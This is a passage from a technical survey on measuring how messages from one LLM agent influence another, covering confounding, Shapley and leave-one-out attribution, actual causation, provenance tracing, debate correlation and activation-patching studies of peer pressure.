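The realised influence in that paper comes from a formula. Each source gets a score, which is the receiver's exposure to it multiplied by the source's standing in the network. The formula raises each score to the power 1/β, where β is the width of the receiver's attention, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the buyer's two partners have scores of 0.7 and 0.3. Their influence is 57% and 43% with wide attention (β = 3), and 94% and 6% with narrow attention (β = 0.3).

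The experiments then built this formula into the software. Each agent saw only the smallest set of sources that accounted for 90% of the calculated influence on it, so with narrow attention the buyer would never read its second partner's messages. In a task where 24 agents each held a different clue, accuracy was 64 percentage points higher with wide attention than with narrow attention. The choice of which messages to pass on can therefore determine what a group concludes, but this result doesn't show that agents who read all the messages would weight them by the formula.

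A separate test asked agents to estimate a number and keep some weight on their own first estimate. The formula's predictions accounted for 74% of the variation in the groups' final estimates. This supports using the formula to summarise group behaviour in this setting, but many different sets of individual influences could give a similar group average. Someone would still have to change the second partner's warning to learn whether the buyer used it.

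### Apparent influence with no influence

Suppose the buyer never reads the partner's messages, but both receive the same daily bulletin in their prompts. On half of all days, the bulletin reports that X is running late. On those days, the partner sends a warning 90% of the time and the buyer chooses Y 80% of the time. On the other days, the figures are 10% and 20%.

In the log, Y places orders after 74% of the days with a warning and 26% of the days without one. The apparent effect is 48 percentage points, and the mutual information is 0.17 bits. Both are larger than the figures for the real warning in the original example, although the true effect here is zero. If the analyst compares only days with the same bulletin, the difference disappears.

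Knowing that a message came before a decision doesn't rule out a common cause. If the partner reads a news page at nine o'clock and the buyer reads the same page at ten, the partner's warning comes before the buyer's order and helps to predict it. Transfer entropy would count this as influence unless the text given to the analyst's model includes the page. Goodall and colleagues say their measure can be read causally only if there are no such hidden common causes, the pattern of the conversation stays stable over time, and the language model predicts the text well.

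Shared training can have the same effect without a shared document. If the buyer and the partner are copies of one model, both may distrust suppliers with a short history. The partner then warns about such suppliers and the buyer avoids them, but the buyer would have avoided them without the warning. Two copies that read the same text still make separate random choices, so in principle the analyst could compare orders with identical inputs, but a log rarely contains the same order twice.

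Confounding can also hide real influence. Suppose half of the buyers lean towards X and choose Y in 5% of runs without a warning and 50% with one. The other half lean towards Y and choose it in 50% of runs without a warning and 95% with one. If the partner warns every buyer who leans towards X and no one else, warned and unwarned buyers in the log will both order from Y 50% of the time. The warning will seem to have no effect, even though it raises every buyer's chance of choosing Y by 45 percentage points.

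The surest remedy is to hold the receiver's history fixed and set the message, as in a reroll. Lowe et al. and Jaques et al. both did this with action probabilities. Jaques et al. also fixed the receiver's internal memory, because it could otherwise have carried a common cause. In the bulletin example, the buyer would then choose Y equally often with either message.

A company that can't rerun its agents could withhold the partner's message in a random 10% of live conversations and compare the orders with those in the rest. With 1,000 conversations and the original 45-point effect, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 9 points. Because the buyers who miss the message are chosen at random, neither the bulletin nor shared training can create a difference on average. The result is an average across conversations, and it includes anything the agents do later because the message never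 arrived.

The company could also measure the confounding with the random-message test from the experiments by Lowe and colleagues. In some conversations, the software would record the partner's real message but send the buyer a neutral line instead. Any link between the recorded message and the buyer's order in those conversations can't have come from the buyer reading the message. In the bulletin example, the whole 48-point difference would remain.

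## How is influence divided among several messages or partners?

Suppose that two partners write to the buying agent, and both warn that X missed two deliveries. A researcher reruns the decision with every combination of warnings:

| Warnings the buyer reads | Orders from Y |
|---|---|
| Neither | 25% |
| Only the first partner's | 70% |
| Only the second partner's | 70% |
| Both | 72% |

Together, the warnings raise the share of orders from Y by 47 percentage points. But removing either warning alone only lowers the share from 72% to 70%. Each warning then seems to have an effect of 2 points, which leaves 43 of the 47 points unexplained. This is overdetermination, in which any one of several messages would have been enough to cause the decision.

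### Two ways to share out 47 points

Researchers call the removal of one message or agent at a time leave-one-out. (C3's leave-one-out baseline is different, since it leaves a message out of an average and not out of the conversation.)

Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members, also count what each warning does without the other. They average each warning's effect over the two orders in which the warnings could be added. Each partner's warning adds 45 points if it comes first and 2 points if it comes second, so each gets a share of 23.5 points, and the two shares add up to 47.

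With n messages, let v(S) be the probability of Y when the buyer reads only the messages in the set S. The Shapley value of message i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other messages, and the fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the messages in S come before message i.

The leave-one-out figure shows what would have happened if one partner had sent nothing while the other still wrote. A company that wants to drop one of the partners needs this figure. But it can't predict the effect of dropping both by adding the two partners' figures, because they sum to 4 points and the actual effect is 47.

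Shapley values divide the total by four rules. The shares add up to the total, messages that contribute equally get equal shares, a message that never changes anything gets nothing, and a message's share depends only on what it adds to each combination of other messages. Young proved in 1985 that no other division follows all four. The rules are sensible for dividing a payment, but 23.5 points is not the effect of any change the company could make to the conversation.

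Shapley values can also be the same in very different situations. Suppose the buyer ignores unconfirmed warnings, so it chooses Y in 27% of runs after either warning alone and in 72% after both. Leave-one-out now gives each warning 45 points, for a total of 90, although the two warnings together add only 47. The Shapley values are still 23.5, since each warning adds 2 points if it comes first and 45 if it comes second. The two cases differ in their interaction, which is the effect of both warnings minus the sum of their separate effects. It is −43 points in the original example and +43 in this one.

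The shares also depend on what counts as one message. If the first partner repeats its warning and the buyer ignores the repetition, the second partner's Shapley value drops from 23.5 to 16.3, and the remaining 30.7 goes to the first partner's two messages. A partner could therefore gain credit by saying everything twice. Owen values, a variant of Shapley values, prevent this by dividing the total among the partners first and then among each partner's messages.

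Both methods need many runs. With 100 runs of each version, the 2-point effect has a margin of error of about 13 points, and detecting it reliably would take about 8,000 runs of each. Shapley values are less noisy here, with a margin of about 9 points on a value of 23.5. But the number of combinations doubles with every message, from 32 for five messages to more than a million for twenty, so researchers usually estimate the values from a sample of the orders in which messages can be added. With only two warnings, the four percentages in the table are more informative than either set of scores.

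### Which warning was a cause?

A researcher can also ask which events caused a particular outcome, instead of dividing an effect. Philosophers call this actual causation. Under the but-for test, familiar from law, an event is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. If either warning alone would have been enough to make the buyer order from Y, neither passes this test, even though the buyer would not have done so if neither had been sent.

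Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition in 2001 that handles such cases, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. One or more events are a cause of an outcome under three conditions:

1. The events and the outcome all happened.
2. If the events had been different, the outcome would not have happened, possibly with some other facts held as they actually were.
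3. No smaller group of these events meets the first two conditions.

Changing only one warning would not have changed the order, but changing both would have changed it to X. So the pair of warnings is the cause, and each warning is part of it. Under the two earlier versions of the definition, each warning is a cause by itself, because the researcher can suppose that the other partner had said nothing.

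The second condition lets us hold facts fixed because one sufficient cause sometimes takes effect before another. Suppose the buyer reads the first warning, strikes X off its list and never opens the second message. Without the first warning, it would have opened the second and struck X off anyway. But if we hold fixed that the second message stayed unopened, removing the first warning leaves X on the list, so the first warning is a cause. No similar step makes the second warning a cause. In Halpern's own example, two children throw rocks at a bottle, and only the first rock to arrive breaks it. Leave-one-out and Shapley values do not capture this difference because they use only the final orders, which could be the same whether or not the buyer opened the second message.

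The result depends on which facts the researcher includes in the model. In Halpern's example, lightning and a dropped match would each have been enough to start a forest fire, and each is only part of the cause. If the model also records how the fire came about, each becomes a cause by itself. Halpern considers this an advantage, since someone who records the mechanism presumably cares about it. But it also means two careful analysts can disagree about the same case.

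The definition also assumes that the facts in the model fully determine the outcome, but a buyer's decision is partly random. The percentages still limit how often each situation can arise. Suppose that, with the sampling noise held fixed, a warning can only push the buyer towards Y. Out of 100 runs with both warnings, 72 end in Y. In 25 of these, the buyer would have chosen Y with no warning, and in another 43 to 45, either warning alone was enough. So in about 60% of the orders from Y, each warning was part of the cause even though the buyer would still have chosen Y without it.

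Lyu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *CAM*, applied the definition to teams of coding agents. They mainly studied MetaGPT, in which agents with roles such as product manager pass planning documents to one another before the team writes code. The researchers split these documents into 12 features, including the problem statement, the data structures and the programming language. For problems the team had solved, a language model put plausible errors into one or more features. The researchers then looked for the smallest sets of features that made the code fail when corrupted together, with at most five features in a set and 100 runs per problem.

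Corrupting the problem statement was usually enough by itself, and 97.1% of the sets that contained it had no other feature. For the programming language, the figure was only 21.2%. In the other 78.8%, the error mattered only in combination with errors in other features, so testing one feature at a time would have missed it. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the features had become incompatible with each other. Overdetermination could also explain this pattern. Just as the buyer needs only one warning, the team needs only one correct statement of the language, which another document might supply.

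To rank the features, the researchers gave each one a score of 1/k² for every set of k features it appeared in, and averaged over problems. A warning that was decisive alone would get 1, and each of the two overlapping warnings would get ¼. The rankings agreed well with those of human annotators, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.91, but the annotators were also judging causes from what they read. A repair experiment on problems the team had failed gives better evidence. Improving the three top-ranked features fixed 73.6% of the failures, compared with 27.8% for three random features and 39.4% for the three longest. The search can miss some sets, because it moves on to larger sets after ten unsuccessful attempts in a row and runs each combination only once.

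### Scoring whole teams

Developers often want to know which agent matters rather than which message. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, treat this as a cooperative game, in which v(S) is the team's average performance when only the agents in the set S take part or keep their original form. They point out that an agent's score depends on which outcome the researcher measures, how much weight each combination of agents gets, and how the researcher removes or changes an agent. They compared these choices in teams of four to six GPT-5.4 agents on four benchmarks covering planning in Minecraft, office work, online research and programming.

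Leave-one-out often ranked the agents much as Shapley values did. The average rank correlation was between 0.66 and 0.82, depending on what the researchers did to the agents, and leave-one-out used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens. The rankings agreed better when the team had an essential agent, such as the only one that writes code. Other agents can contribute only after the coder has joined. Shapley values consider agents joining in random order, and the coder is more likely to have joined once most of the team has. Shapley values therefore give most weight to nearly complete teams, the ones leave-one-out tests.

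On the office tasks, the correlation was only 0.10 to 0.50. Two of the agents had the same role, so removing either one made little difference, as with the two warnings. Still, the teams performed about equally well whichever ranking the researchers used to choose which agents to change. Leave-one-out may therefore be good enough for choosing an agent to work on, but a score near zero doesn't show that the agent had nothing to contribute.

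*Agent That Matters*, a related paper with nearly the same title, also found that leave-one-out is a reliable substitute in hierarchical teams. In its tests of MetaGPT on two programming benchmarks, the product manager was close to a veto player, an agent without which the team fails. The quality-assurance engineer contributed almost nothing or made the results worse.

The way a researcher alters agents can change which ones seem important. When Lu and colleagues removed agents from teams with an orchestrator, which assigns the work, a few agents got most of the credit. When they changed the agents' language model instead, the credit was more evenly spread. They also tested improving the top-ranked agent's prompt. Teams succeeded on 48.0% of tasks when that agent was chosen by a leave-one-out ranking based on trying out improved prompts, and on 44.2% when it was chosen by a Shapley ranking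 based on removing agents.

Using a language model to predict how a team would perform without one of its agents takes less computation than rerunning the team without that agent, but is much less accurate. On the Minecraft tasks, these predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because the model predicted success where the smaller team failed.

None of these scores isolates the effect of messages, because removing an agent removes its work as well as its messages. A coder, for example, can be essential to a team without persuading any other agent.

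Giloni, Picardi and colleagues (2025), in *CAIR*, come closer by changing what an agent writes. For each agent in turn, a language model replaces its output with one that is as different as possible but still valid, and the rest of the workflow runs again. The agent's influence score is

0.6 × (change in final output − a × change in agent's output) + 0.4 × change in which agents act, and in what order

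where a is the share of the workflow that was still to come, counting the agent itself. The method measures changes in text by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. To save time later, it scores one typical request of each kind in advance and reuses those scores for similar requests.

The researchers built 30 workflows with 230 functions in total. No true ranking of the agents existed, so they made a reference ranking. They fitted a model to 150 requests per function and used a method based on Shapley values to find which agents best predicted the final output. CAIR picked the same top agent as this reference in 76% of cases, compared with 49% for the better of two scores based only on how the agents were connected. It matched the whole ranking in 29% of cases, compared with 9%. Because the reference ranking is an estimate from logs, these figures don't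 show that CAIR identified causes correctly.

CAIR's ranking of agents was useful for deciding where to apply safety filters. Filtering only the top-ranked half made nine workflows about 28% faster than filtering all the agents, but the share of non-toxic outputs fell by about 5%.

CAIR would probably give misleading scores for the two warnings. It changes one agent's output at a time, so when one warning is changed, the other would keep the order at Y. An order from X and an order from Y can differ by a single letter, so their embeddings may barely differ. CAIR also counts chance variation as influence, as does any comparison with a single recorded run.

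### When one partner influences another

So far, the two partners have written independently. Suppose instead that the second partner warns the buyer only because it has read the first partner's warning. The transcript and the four percentages in the opening table could be the same. But if the researcher removes the first warning and regenerates everything after it, the second warning disappears too, and orders from Y fall from 72% to 25%.

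| Method | First partner | Second partner |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, other messages fixed | 2 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out, later messages regenerated | 47 | 2 |
| Shapley values, other messages fixed | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| Shapley values, later messages regenerated | 46 | 1 |

When the messages are regenerated, the first partner gets nearly all the credit, because the second would have said nothing without the first. The fixed version divides influence between the texts the buyer read, and the regenerated version between the partners' decisions to write them.

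An action can also have its effect partly through other agents and partly through the environment. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) separates these two parts. In its main example, an AI assistant recommends treatments for a simulated patient with sepsis, and a clinician can override them. The treatment fails, but the researchers estimate that it would have had an 82% chance of succeeding if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10.

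They then simulate a hybrid case. From step 11 on, the clinician and the AI act as they would have acted after the override, but the patient receives the original treatment at step 10. This gives an average gain of about 0.374, which must have come through the agents' later actions. The rest of the effect came through the patient's condition:

total effect = (hybrid − actual) + (override − hybrid) = 0.374 + 0.446 = 0.82

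About 46% of the effect therefore passed through the agents and 54% through the patient. The researchers divide the agents' part with Shapley values, because the effect through the AI alone and the effect through the clinician alone don't sum to their joint effect. Across 8,728 alternative actions, the sum differed from the joint effect by up to 95%. In the example, a little over a quarter of the total effect passed through the AI's later recommendations. The researchers suggest that a clinician who couldn't have predicted those recommendations should not be blamed for that part.

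This method is less suitable for crediting advice. In another experiment, a language model acted as a planner, directing two actors in a grid world. The researchers made one actor pick up a different object, the planner told it to deliver the object somewhere else, and it did. The planner got a score of zero and the actor got the agents' entire share of the effect, because only the actor could change the environment directly. By the same reasoning, a partner whose warning leads the buyer to order from Y would get no credit. The results also depend on an assumption about chance that the outcomes can't confirm, as does any account of what would have happened in a single run if something had been different.

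### Tracing a claim through earlier turns

Influence can also pass through several turns of the same conversation. For example, the buyer might justify its order by citing "X's poor delivery record", a phrase it may have taken from its own summary two turns earlier. That summary condensed the partner's warning, which restated a line in a delivery log. Methods that score all the earlier text at once tend to attribute the phrase to the summary and trace it no further. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) calls this provenance collapse.

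Their method works backwards from a chosen phrase:

1. An existing attribution method, such as one that averages the model's attention weights, scores every earlier turn for its relevance to the phrase.
2. The tracer keeps up to three of the highest-scoring turns.
3. If a turn came from the assistant, the tracer repeats the process on that turn. If it is a tool result, the tracer goes to the request that produced it and continues from there.
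4. The trace ends when it reaches a user message or the system's instructions, or after eight steps.

The result is a graph in which each turn points to the earlier turns it drew on. In one airline conversation, an assistant told a customer that their travel insurance would provide a full refund. A single pass pointed to a message that confirmed the cancellation but didn't mention insurance. The recursive trace went back to the assistant's earlier decision that the customer was eligible, and from there to the customer's statement that they were ill.

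Tang and colleagues tested the method on 3,970 phrases from 685 conversations between users and tool-using assistants. Across four small open models, recursion raised source recall, the share of original sources that the trace reached, from 11–38% with a single pass to 82–94%. Returning more turns naturally raises recall, but precision did not fall sharply. With the two best attention-based methods, a score that also penalises wrong links rose by 23 to 44 points.

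The method recovers textual provenance, meaning where the information in a phrase came from. It works on a finished transcript and doesn't test whether the assistant would have acted differently without a source. In the larger of the two datasets, GPT-4.1 wrote the assistant's turns, while the attention weights came from other models that only read them. Language models also supplied the correct answers by annotating where each phrase seemed to originate. The researchers acknowledge that matching these annotations doesn't mean matching the model's internal causal graph.

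One of the scoring methods they tried is closer to a causal test, because it removes a source and measures how much less probable the phrase becomes. But this measures the effect on the wording for the model doing the reading, with the rest of the conversation held fixed. If the buyer chose Y for its price and mentioned the deliveries only to justify the order, a trace would still lead to the partner's warning, even though a reroll would show that the order didn't depend on it.

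The trace is still a good way to choose which messages to test by rerunning. It could also show that two partners' warnings came from the same delivery log, although the researchers did not test it on conversations between several agents.

### How much is agreement worth?

When partners have read each other's messages, their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of partners suggests. Batra and colleagues measured how much weaker in their debates between three copies of a model. They scored each agent's answer as right or wrong and estimated ρ, the correlation between the agents' scores on the same question. The number of effective independent voters is

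n_eff = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each agent's score has variance σ², the average of three scores with pairwise correlation ρ has variance (σ²/3)(1 + 2ρ), while the average of n independent scores has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives n = 3/(1 + 2ρ). Three agents therefore count as three voters if their errors are independent, and as one if they are always right or wrong together.

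On questions where the three agents had disagreed at first, twelve rounds of debate reduced them to 1.02–1.07 effective voters (correlations of 0.90–0.97). In the matched control, where they reconsidered alone, there were 1.70–2.10 effective voters (correlations of 0.21–0.38). Copies of one model therefore share many errors even when they never communicate, and debate removes most of their remaining independence.

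A debate can produce a value near 1 without doing harm. If one agent knew the answer and convinced the other two, all three would be right, but the formula would still count them as one voter. There was little sign that this happened, though. In the shorter, three-round debates, the final majority was only about one percentage point more accurate than the initial vote, and for one of the three models even that gain could have been chance. All three agents agreed on a wrong answer more often after debate than after reflection, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. Groups that began with a two-to-one split and ended in agreement settled on the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time.

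The same issue affects how a buyer should respond to a second warning. Suppose a warning is four times as likely if X is unreliable as if it isn't. Two independent warnings then multiply the odds that X is unreliable by 16, but a warning and a copy of it multiply them by only 4. In the opening example, the first warning multiplied the buyer's odds of choosing Y by 7 and the second by only 1.1. The response to the second warning is reasonable if the second partner was repeating the first, but probably too small if the second partner had checked the delivery records itself.

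## What does copying activations between runs show about a message's effect?

Rerunning the supplier conversation shows that the warning raises the share of orders from Y by 45 points, but it doesn't show what the warning changes inside the buyer's model. Activation patching tests which of the model's activations are enough to reproduce at least part of this effect.

### Three runs and a ratio

The method compares the same decision in three runs:

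1. In the original run, the buyer reads the warning. The researcher records its activations and the log-odds of Y.
2. In the reference run, the buyer reads the reference message, and the researcher records the log-odds again.
3. In the patched run, the buyer reads the reference message, but at chosen layers and tokens the researcher overwrites its activations with those from the original run. The model then computes the rest from this mixture.

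The recovery ratio is the share of the message effect that the copied activations reproduce on their own:

recovery ratio = (patched − reference) / (original − reference)

In the supplier example, the log-odds of Y are 0.85 with the warning (70%) and −1.10 without it (25%). Suppose they are 0.50 in the patched run (62%). The ratio is then

(0.50 + 1.10) / (0.85 + 1.10) = 1.60 / 1.95 ≈ 0.82

so the copied activations reproduce about 82% of the effect. A ratio of zero means that the patch changed nothing, and a negative ratio means that it moved the decision the other way. If the buyer names a supplier immediately, the researcher can read the probabilities of both names from the model, so one pass per run is enough.

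Each copied activation needs a matching token in the other run. If the warning has twenty tokens and the reference message has five, fifteen of the recorded positions have no counterpart. Meng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Circuits Behind Multi-Agent Echo Chambers*, solve this in one experiment by shuffling the message's tokens, which keeps its length the same. But a shuffled warning still contains the words "X", "missed" and "deliveries", so the comparison leaves out whatever the buyer learns from the words alone. Meng, Yu and colleagues also patch only tokens after the message, such as the markers that end a chat turn, because the text there is identical in both runs. This works even when there is no reference message. Batra and colleagues, who patched descriptions of a partner, wrote all their descriptions to have the same number of tokens.

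Researchers usually average the effects over many conversations before dividing, because the ratio for one conversation is unstable when the message hardly mattered. If the warning moved the log-odds by 0.05 and the patch moved them by 0.15, the ratio would be 3. But an average can hide large errors. Meng and colleagues construct an example with two conversations, given here as the log-odds of Y:

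| | Reference | Original | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation 1 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Conversation 2 | −2 | 1 | −1 |

In the two conversations, the message moves the log-odds by 1 and 3, and the patch moves them by 3 and 1. Both average 2, so the recovery ratio is 1, although the patched buyer favours the wrong supplier each time. Researchers should also report how often the patched run gives the same decision as the original. With two options, the decisions always match if the patching error is smaller than the original lead. In the supplier example, the error is 0.35 and the lead is 0.85, so Y remains the more likely choice.

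### Why late activations recover almost everything

Each token has a running vector, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into probabilities for the next token. Copying that vector from the original run therefore gives a recovery ratio of 1 for any message and any decision. This result doesn't explain how the warning worked, because a vector copied from the same position in a conversation where Y was cheaper could also make the buyer choose Y.

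Copying activations at enough tokens gives full recovery at earlier layers too. Meng and colleagues prove this for two messages that occupy the same positions. If a researcher restores the activations at every message token and every later token in any single layer, the patched run matches the original exactly. Activations at tokens before the message can't depend on it, so nothing from the reference message is left to affect the decision.

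A high ratio is more informative when it comes from a few tokens or an early layer. When a researcher patches one layer at a time at the final token, recovery typically starts near zero and rises to 1, because fewer layers remain in which information from the reference message can reach that token and undo the patch. At the tokens of the warning itself, recovery starts at 1, because replacing the activations before the first layer is the same as replacing the words. It then falls to zero as information from the warning finishes moving to later tokens. The layers where these curves change show roughly where the information moves from the warning to the decision.

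### Copying from the right message and the wrong one

Meng and colleagues tested whether a patch reproduces the effect of a single message. They used 2WikiMultiHopQA, or 2Wiki, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. They divided the passages among three agents, and one agent, the receiver, chose between two answers. The researchers gave the receiver one message at a time and compared its choice with the one it made without that message. They patched the activations at the last token before the answer, in six layers. The table shows how often the patch reproduced the new answer when the message had changed the receiver's choice.

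| Source of the copied change | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| The same message | 97.8% | 96.7% |
| Another message about the same question | 41.1% | 55.1% |

The researchers rescaled the other message's change to the same size, so a weaker patch doesn't explain the gap. The gap is good evidence that the activation changes were specific to each message. The other message's change may still have worked fairly often because two messages about the same question can favour the same answer.

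The figures near 97% are less impressive than they look, because the patch covered the last token before the answer, where little computation remains. Qwen3-4B's figure also rests on fewer than a hundred changed answers, since messages changed its answer only about 7% of the time.

Patching earlier tokens worked much less well in a synthetic task. Several agents shared a passage that supported a wrong answer, while another agent had evidence for the right one. The experiment used a shuffled message as the reference and patched the prompt tokens between the message and the start of the answer. Patching these tokens reproduced only 16.4% of the changed answers in Gemma-3-4B, 4.9% in Qwen3-8B and 1.3% in Qwen3-4B. A likely reason is that the unpatched tokens at the start of the answer could still attend directly to the shuffled message. The two experiments also differed in task and reference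 message, so token position may not explain the whole difference.

As a control in the synthetic task, the researchers swapped the agents' roles in a separate run, so the original receiver sent a message to the original sender. They recorded the resulting change in the original sender's activations, rescaled it and added it to the original receiver's activations. This moved the average decision in the opposite direction from the original message and reproduced at most 0.3% of the changed answers.

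This result makes it unlikely that just any message would have had the same effect. But the two agents had opposing evidence, so the message sent in the other direction probably supported the other answer. That would explain the reversal even if the activations contained only "choose A" or "choose B" and none of the reasons.

Some of the change also seems generic. On Gemma-3-4B, Meng and colleagues averaged the activation changes from 120 questions and applied the average to 240 new ones. The average moved decisions in the direction of the original message, even when it came from the reversed roles.

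Activation changes can be useful for prediction even when they explain little. A simple scorer learned to choose which messages to deliver, using the sender's and receiver's activations as well as the text. When Qwen3-8B wrote its own answers to 2Wiki questions, accuracy was 61.5% with this scorer and 56.7% with one that used only the text. For Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 42.9% and 38.3%.

### Where peer pressure reaches the answer

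A researcher can also copy activations in the other direction, from a run without the message into a run with it, to test whether this undoes the message's effect. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Not Just RLHF*. They selected 400 humanities questions that the model answered correctly with a probability above 80%. Showing it arguments from three other models for the same wrong answer lowered the average probability of the correct answer by 76 percentage points.

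The researchers patched the final token before the answer, one layer at a time.

| Patched layer, of 32 | Share of the lost probability restored |
|---|---|
| 10 to 12 | No detectable effect |
| 14 | 38% |
| 16 | 87% |
| 18 or later | About 97% |

Patching the last layers was bound to restore nearly everything, so the recovery at layer 18 is more informative. It was almost complete by then, which means the final token took in little more from the peers' messages after that layer. Patching at layers 10 to 12 had no effect, but the messages may still have left a trace there, because the patch replaced only the final token's activations and later layers could take in information from the messages again.

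The researchers also separately patched each layer's attention and its feed-forward part, which processes each token on its own. At layer 17, patching attention alone restored 55 percentage points, while patching the feed-forward part restored none. This fits the idea that attention was moving information from the peers' messages to the final token in these layers. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern in the same range of layers.

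Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method the paper's title refers to, is unlikely to be the main reason models give in to peer pressure, though many researchers blame it for models' tendency to agree with people. Kumarappan and Mujoo compared models from four families before and after such training, under three kinds of peer pressure. In 10 of the 12 comparisons, the models gave in at least as often before the training as after it.

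The amount of pressure depended on how the prompt presented the messages and how many peers were wrong. Chat models mark each part of the text as coming from the user, the model itself or a tool. In one experiment, four peers each argued for an answer, and the researchers measured how often the model yielded to the wrong one:

| Peers arguing for the wrong answer | Messages in the user's turn | Messages in the model's own turns |
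|---|---|---|
| Three of four | 12.75% | 60.25% |
| All four | 80.25% | 97.50% |

When the messages appeared as tool results, the model yielded 76.75% of the time with three wrong peers. Tests with five and six peers gave similar results. One correct peer was usually enough to keep the model from yielding when the messages appeared in the user's turn, but the proportion of wrong peers mattered more when they appeared in the model's own turns. The patching curves rose in the same layers for both presentations, but rose higher when the pressure was stronger. For a buying agent, where the software inserts a partner's warning could therefore matter as much as how many partners send one.

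These percentages are less reliable than the main patching results, which use the model's final answer probabilities. The researchers measured yielding from activations instead, counting the model as yielding if its activations at layer 25 were closer to the average for the wrong answer than for the right one. The prompt also ended with "The correct answer is (", which pushed the model to answer immediately. Without this ending, and with averages recalculated for the new position, yielding was 68% when all four peers were wrong and 8% when none were. But when the researchers calculated the averages from 2,000 questions instead of 400, the figures became 49% and 39%. They attribute this to the wider range of subjects in the larger set.

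In a smaller experiment on 50 questions, the researchers copied activations between runs with two different sets of messages. The average probability of the correct answer was 17.6% with three wrong peers and 84.2% with two wrong peers and one correct one. Copying from the run with the correct peer into the run without it raised the probability from 17.6% to 59.9%, averaged over layers 14 to 18. Copying the other way lowered it from 84.2% to 59.5%. The recovery ratios, which measure how much of the gap in probability the copying closed, are 64% and 37%. The same activations can therefore seem more or less important depending on the direction of copying, because the text around them differs.

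### Information a probe can read before it affects the output

A partner's message can also reveal how competent the partner is, which may affect how much weight the buyer should give its warning. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, looked for this information in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. They generated 28 conversations in which two agents planned a research project. Each agent played a high-school student, a junior researcher, a researcher or a professor, but never stated its credentials, so the model had to infer its partner's expertise from what the partner wrote.

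A probe at layer 8 could identify the partner's level with 79% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing, but accuracy fell to near chance by layer 40. To test whether this information affected later computation, the researchers measured the difference in activations between conversations that differed in one participant's expertise. They added this difference to one conversation's activations and used a probe near the end of the network to measure how much of the change remained.

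| Layer where the researchers added the difference | Share of the difference that reached the late probe |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.01 |
| 36 | 0.86 |
| 40 and later | More than 0.90 |

Random changes of the same size did not produce this pattern. So the layer where a probe reads information best can be a poor place to change how the model uses that information.

The result is weaker evidence that the early information goes unused. The researchers recorded activations only at the token just before the model's next turn. After a change at layer 8, later layers could attend to the partner's actual words again and overwrite the change, as they probably did in the peer-pressure experiment. The partner's expertise might therefore still affect the output by another path. The high values in later layers are partly automatic, because a change made there passes through few layers before the probe reads it.

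The late probe also didn't measure a decision, and it operated where partner expertise was hard to read. Okamoto and Sarti found that late patches replaced about a third of the model's five most likely next tokens, while patches at layer 8 left them almost unchanged, but a different next word doesn't necessarily mean different advice. All the conversations came from essentially the same model that the researchers later studied, which may have made its own writing patterns easier to recognise.

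Batra and colleagues show more directly that readable information can have little effect on a model's choice. Given one partner described as a professor and one described as an ordinary person, a probe on Qwen3.5-9B correctly identified which was which 85% of the time. But their earlier experiment showed that status mattered much less to the model's choice than the partner's track record.

A larger effect could come from a larger change in activations, so the researchers rescaled the changes for track record and status to the same size and patched them at the final token. Track record still had about four times the effect of status in Qwen, 14 times in Llama and 1.4 times in Gemma. A probe on the buying agent might similarly detect that the partner is a senior manager, even if that fact hardly affects the order.

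### Blocking attention to the partner

Patching tests whether certain activations are enough to reproduce an effect. To find out whether a route is necessary, researchers can block it. In an attention knockout, they prevent later tokens from attending to the partner's message. Batra and colleagues did this in every attention layer, for every token after the messages of the partners who disagreed with the receiver. They calculated the share of influence removed as

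share removed = (intact − blocked) / (intact − neutral text)

where each term is the log-odds of the partner's answer against the receiver's previous one. For the last term, they replaced the partners' messages with neutral text of the same length.

| Model | Share of partner influence removed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 75% to 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 132% | 122% to 144% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 117% | 111% to 123% |

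A share above 100% is possible because blocking a message and replacing it with neutral text are different changes. For example, if the buyer's log-odds of Y are 0.85 with the warning, −1.10 with neutral text and −1.70 when the buyer can't attend to the warning, the share removed is 2.55 / 1.95, or 131%. The share exceeds 100% because the buyer favours X even more with the message blocked than with neutral text in its place, not because the warning had more than its full effect.

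Such a difference has at least two possible explanations. The neutral text repeated the sentence "Let me work through this carefully", which may have encouraged the receiver to reconsider. Blocking attention may also disturb the computation in ways unrelated to the message. As a control, the researchers stopped the final token from attending to part of the receiver's own earlier response. This increased the partners' influence by 14% in Qwen and 20% in Gemma, so blocking text does not always reduce it.

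In Qwen, about a fifth of the influence remained even though no later token could attend to the partners' messages. Only 8 of Qwen's 32 layers use full attention. The other 24 are recurrent, which means they keep a running summary of the text and update it at each token. An attention mask can't remove the partners' messages from that summary. This probably explains the remaining influence, although a comparison of three models can't rule out that other differences between them are responsible.

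For further evidence, the researchers used a prompt that said the partner had a poor track record, but overwrote the activations at those few words with activations from a prompt that described a strong record. At layer 12, this recovered only 24% of the effect of changing the description itself in Qwen and 3% in Llama. At the same relative depth in Gemma, it recovered 6%.

By layer 12, the later tokens already contained most of the description's information, so the replacement came too late to transfer much. The weak transfer therefore doesn't show that the description was unimportant. The higher figure for Qwen means that the information stayed at its original position for longer. The researchers see this as support for a different route in the hybrid model, but the information may only move later in Qwen, and the result doesn't show which layers move it.

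### Changing activations throughout a game

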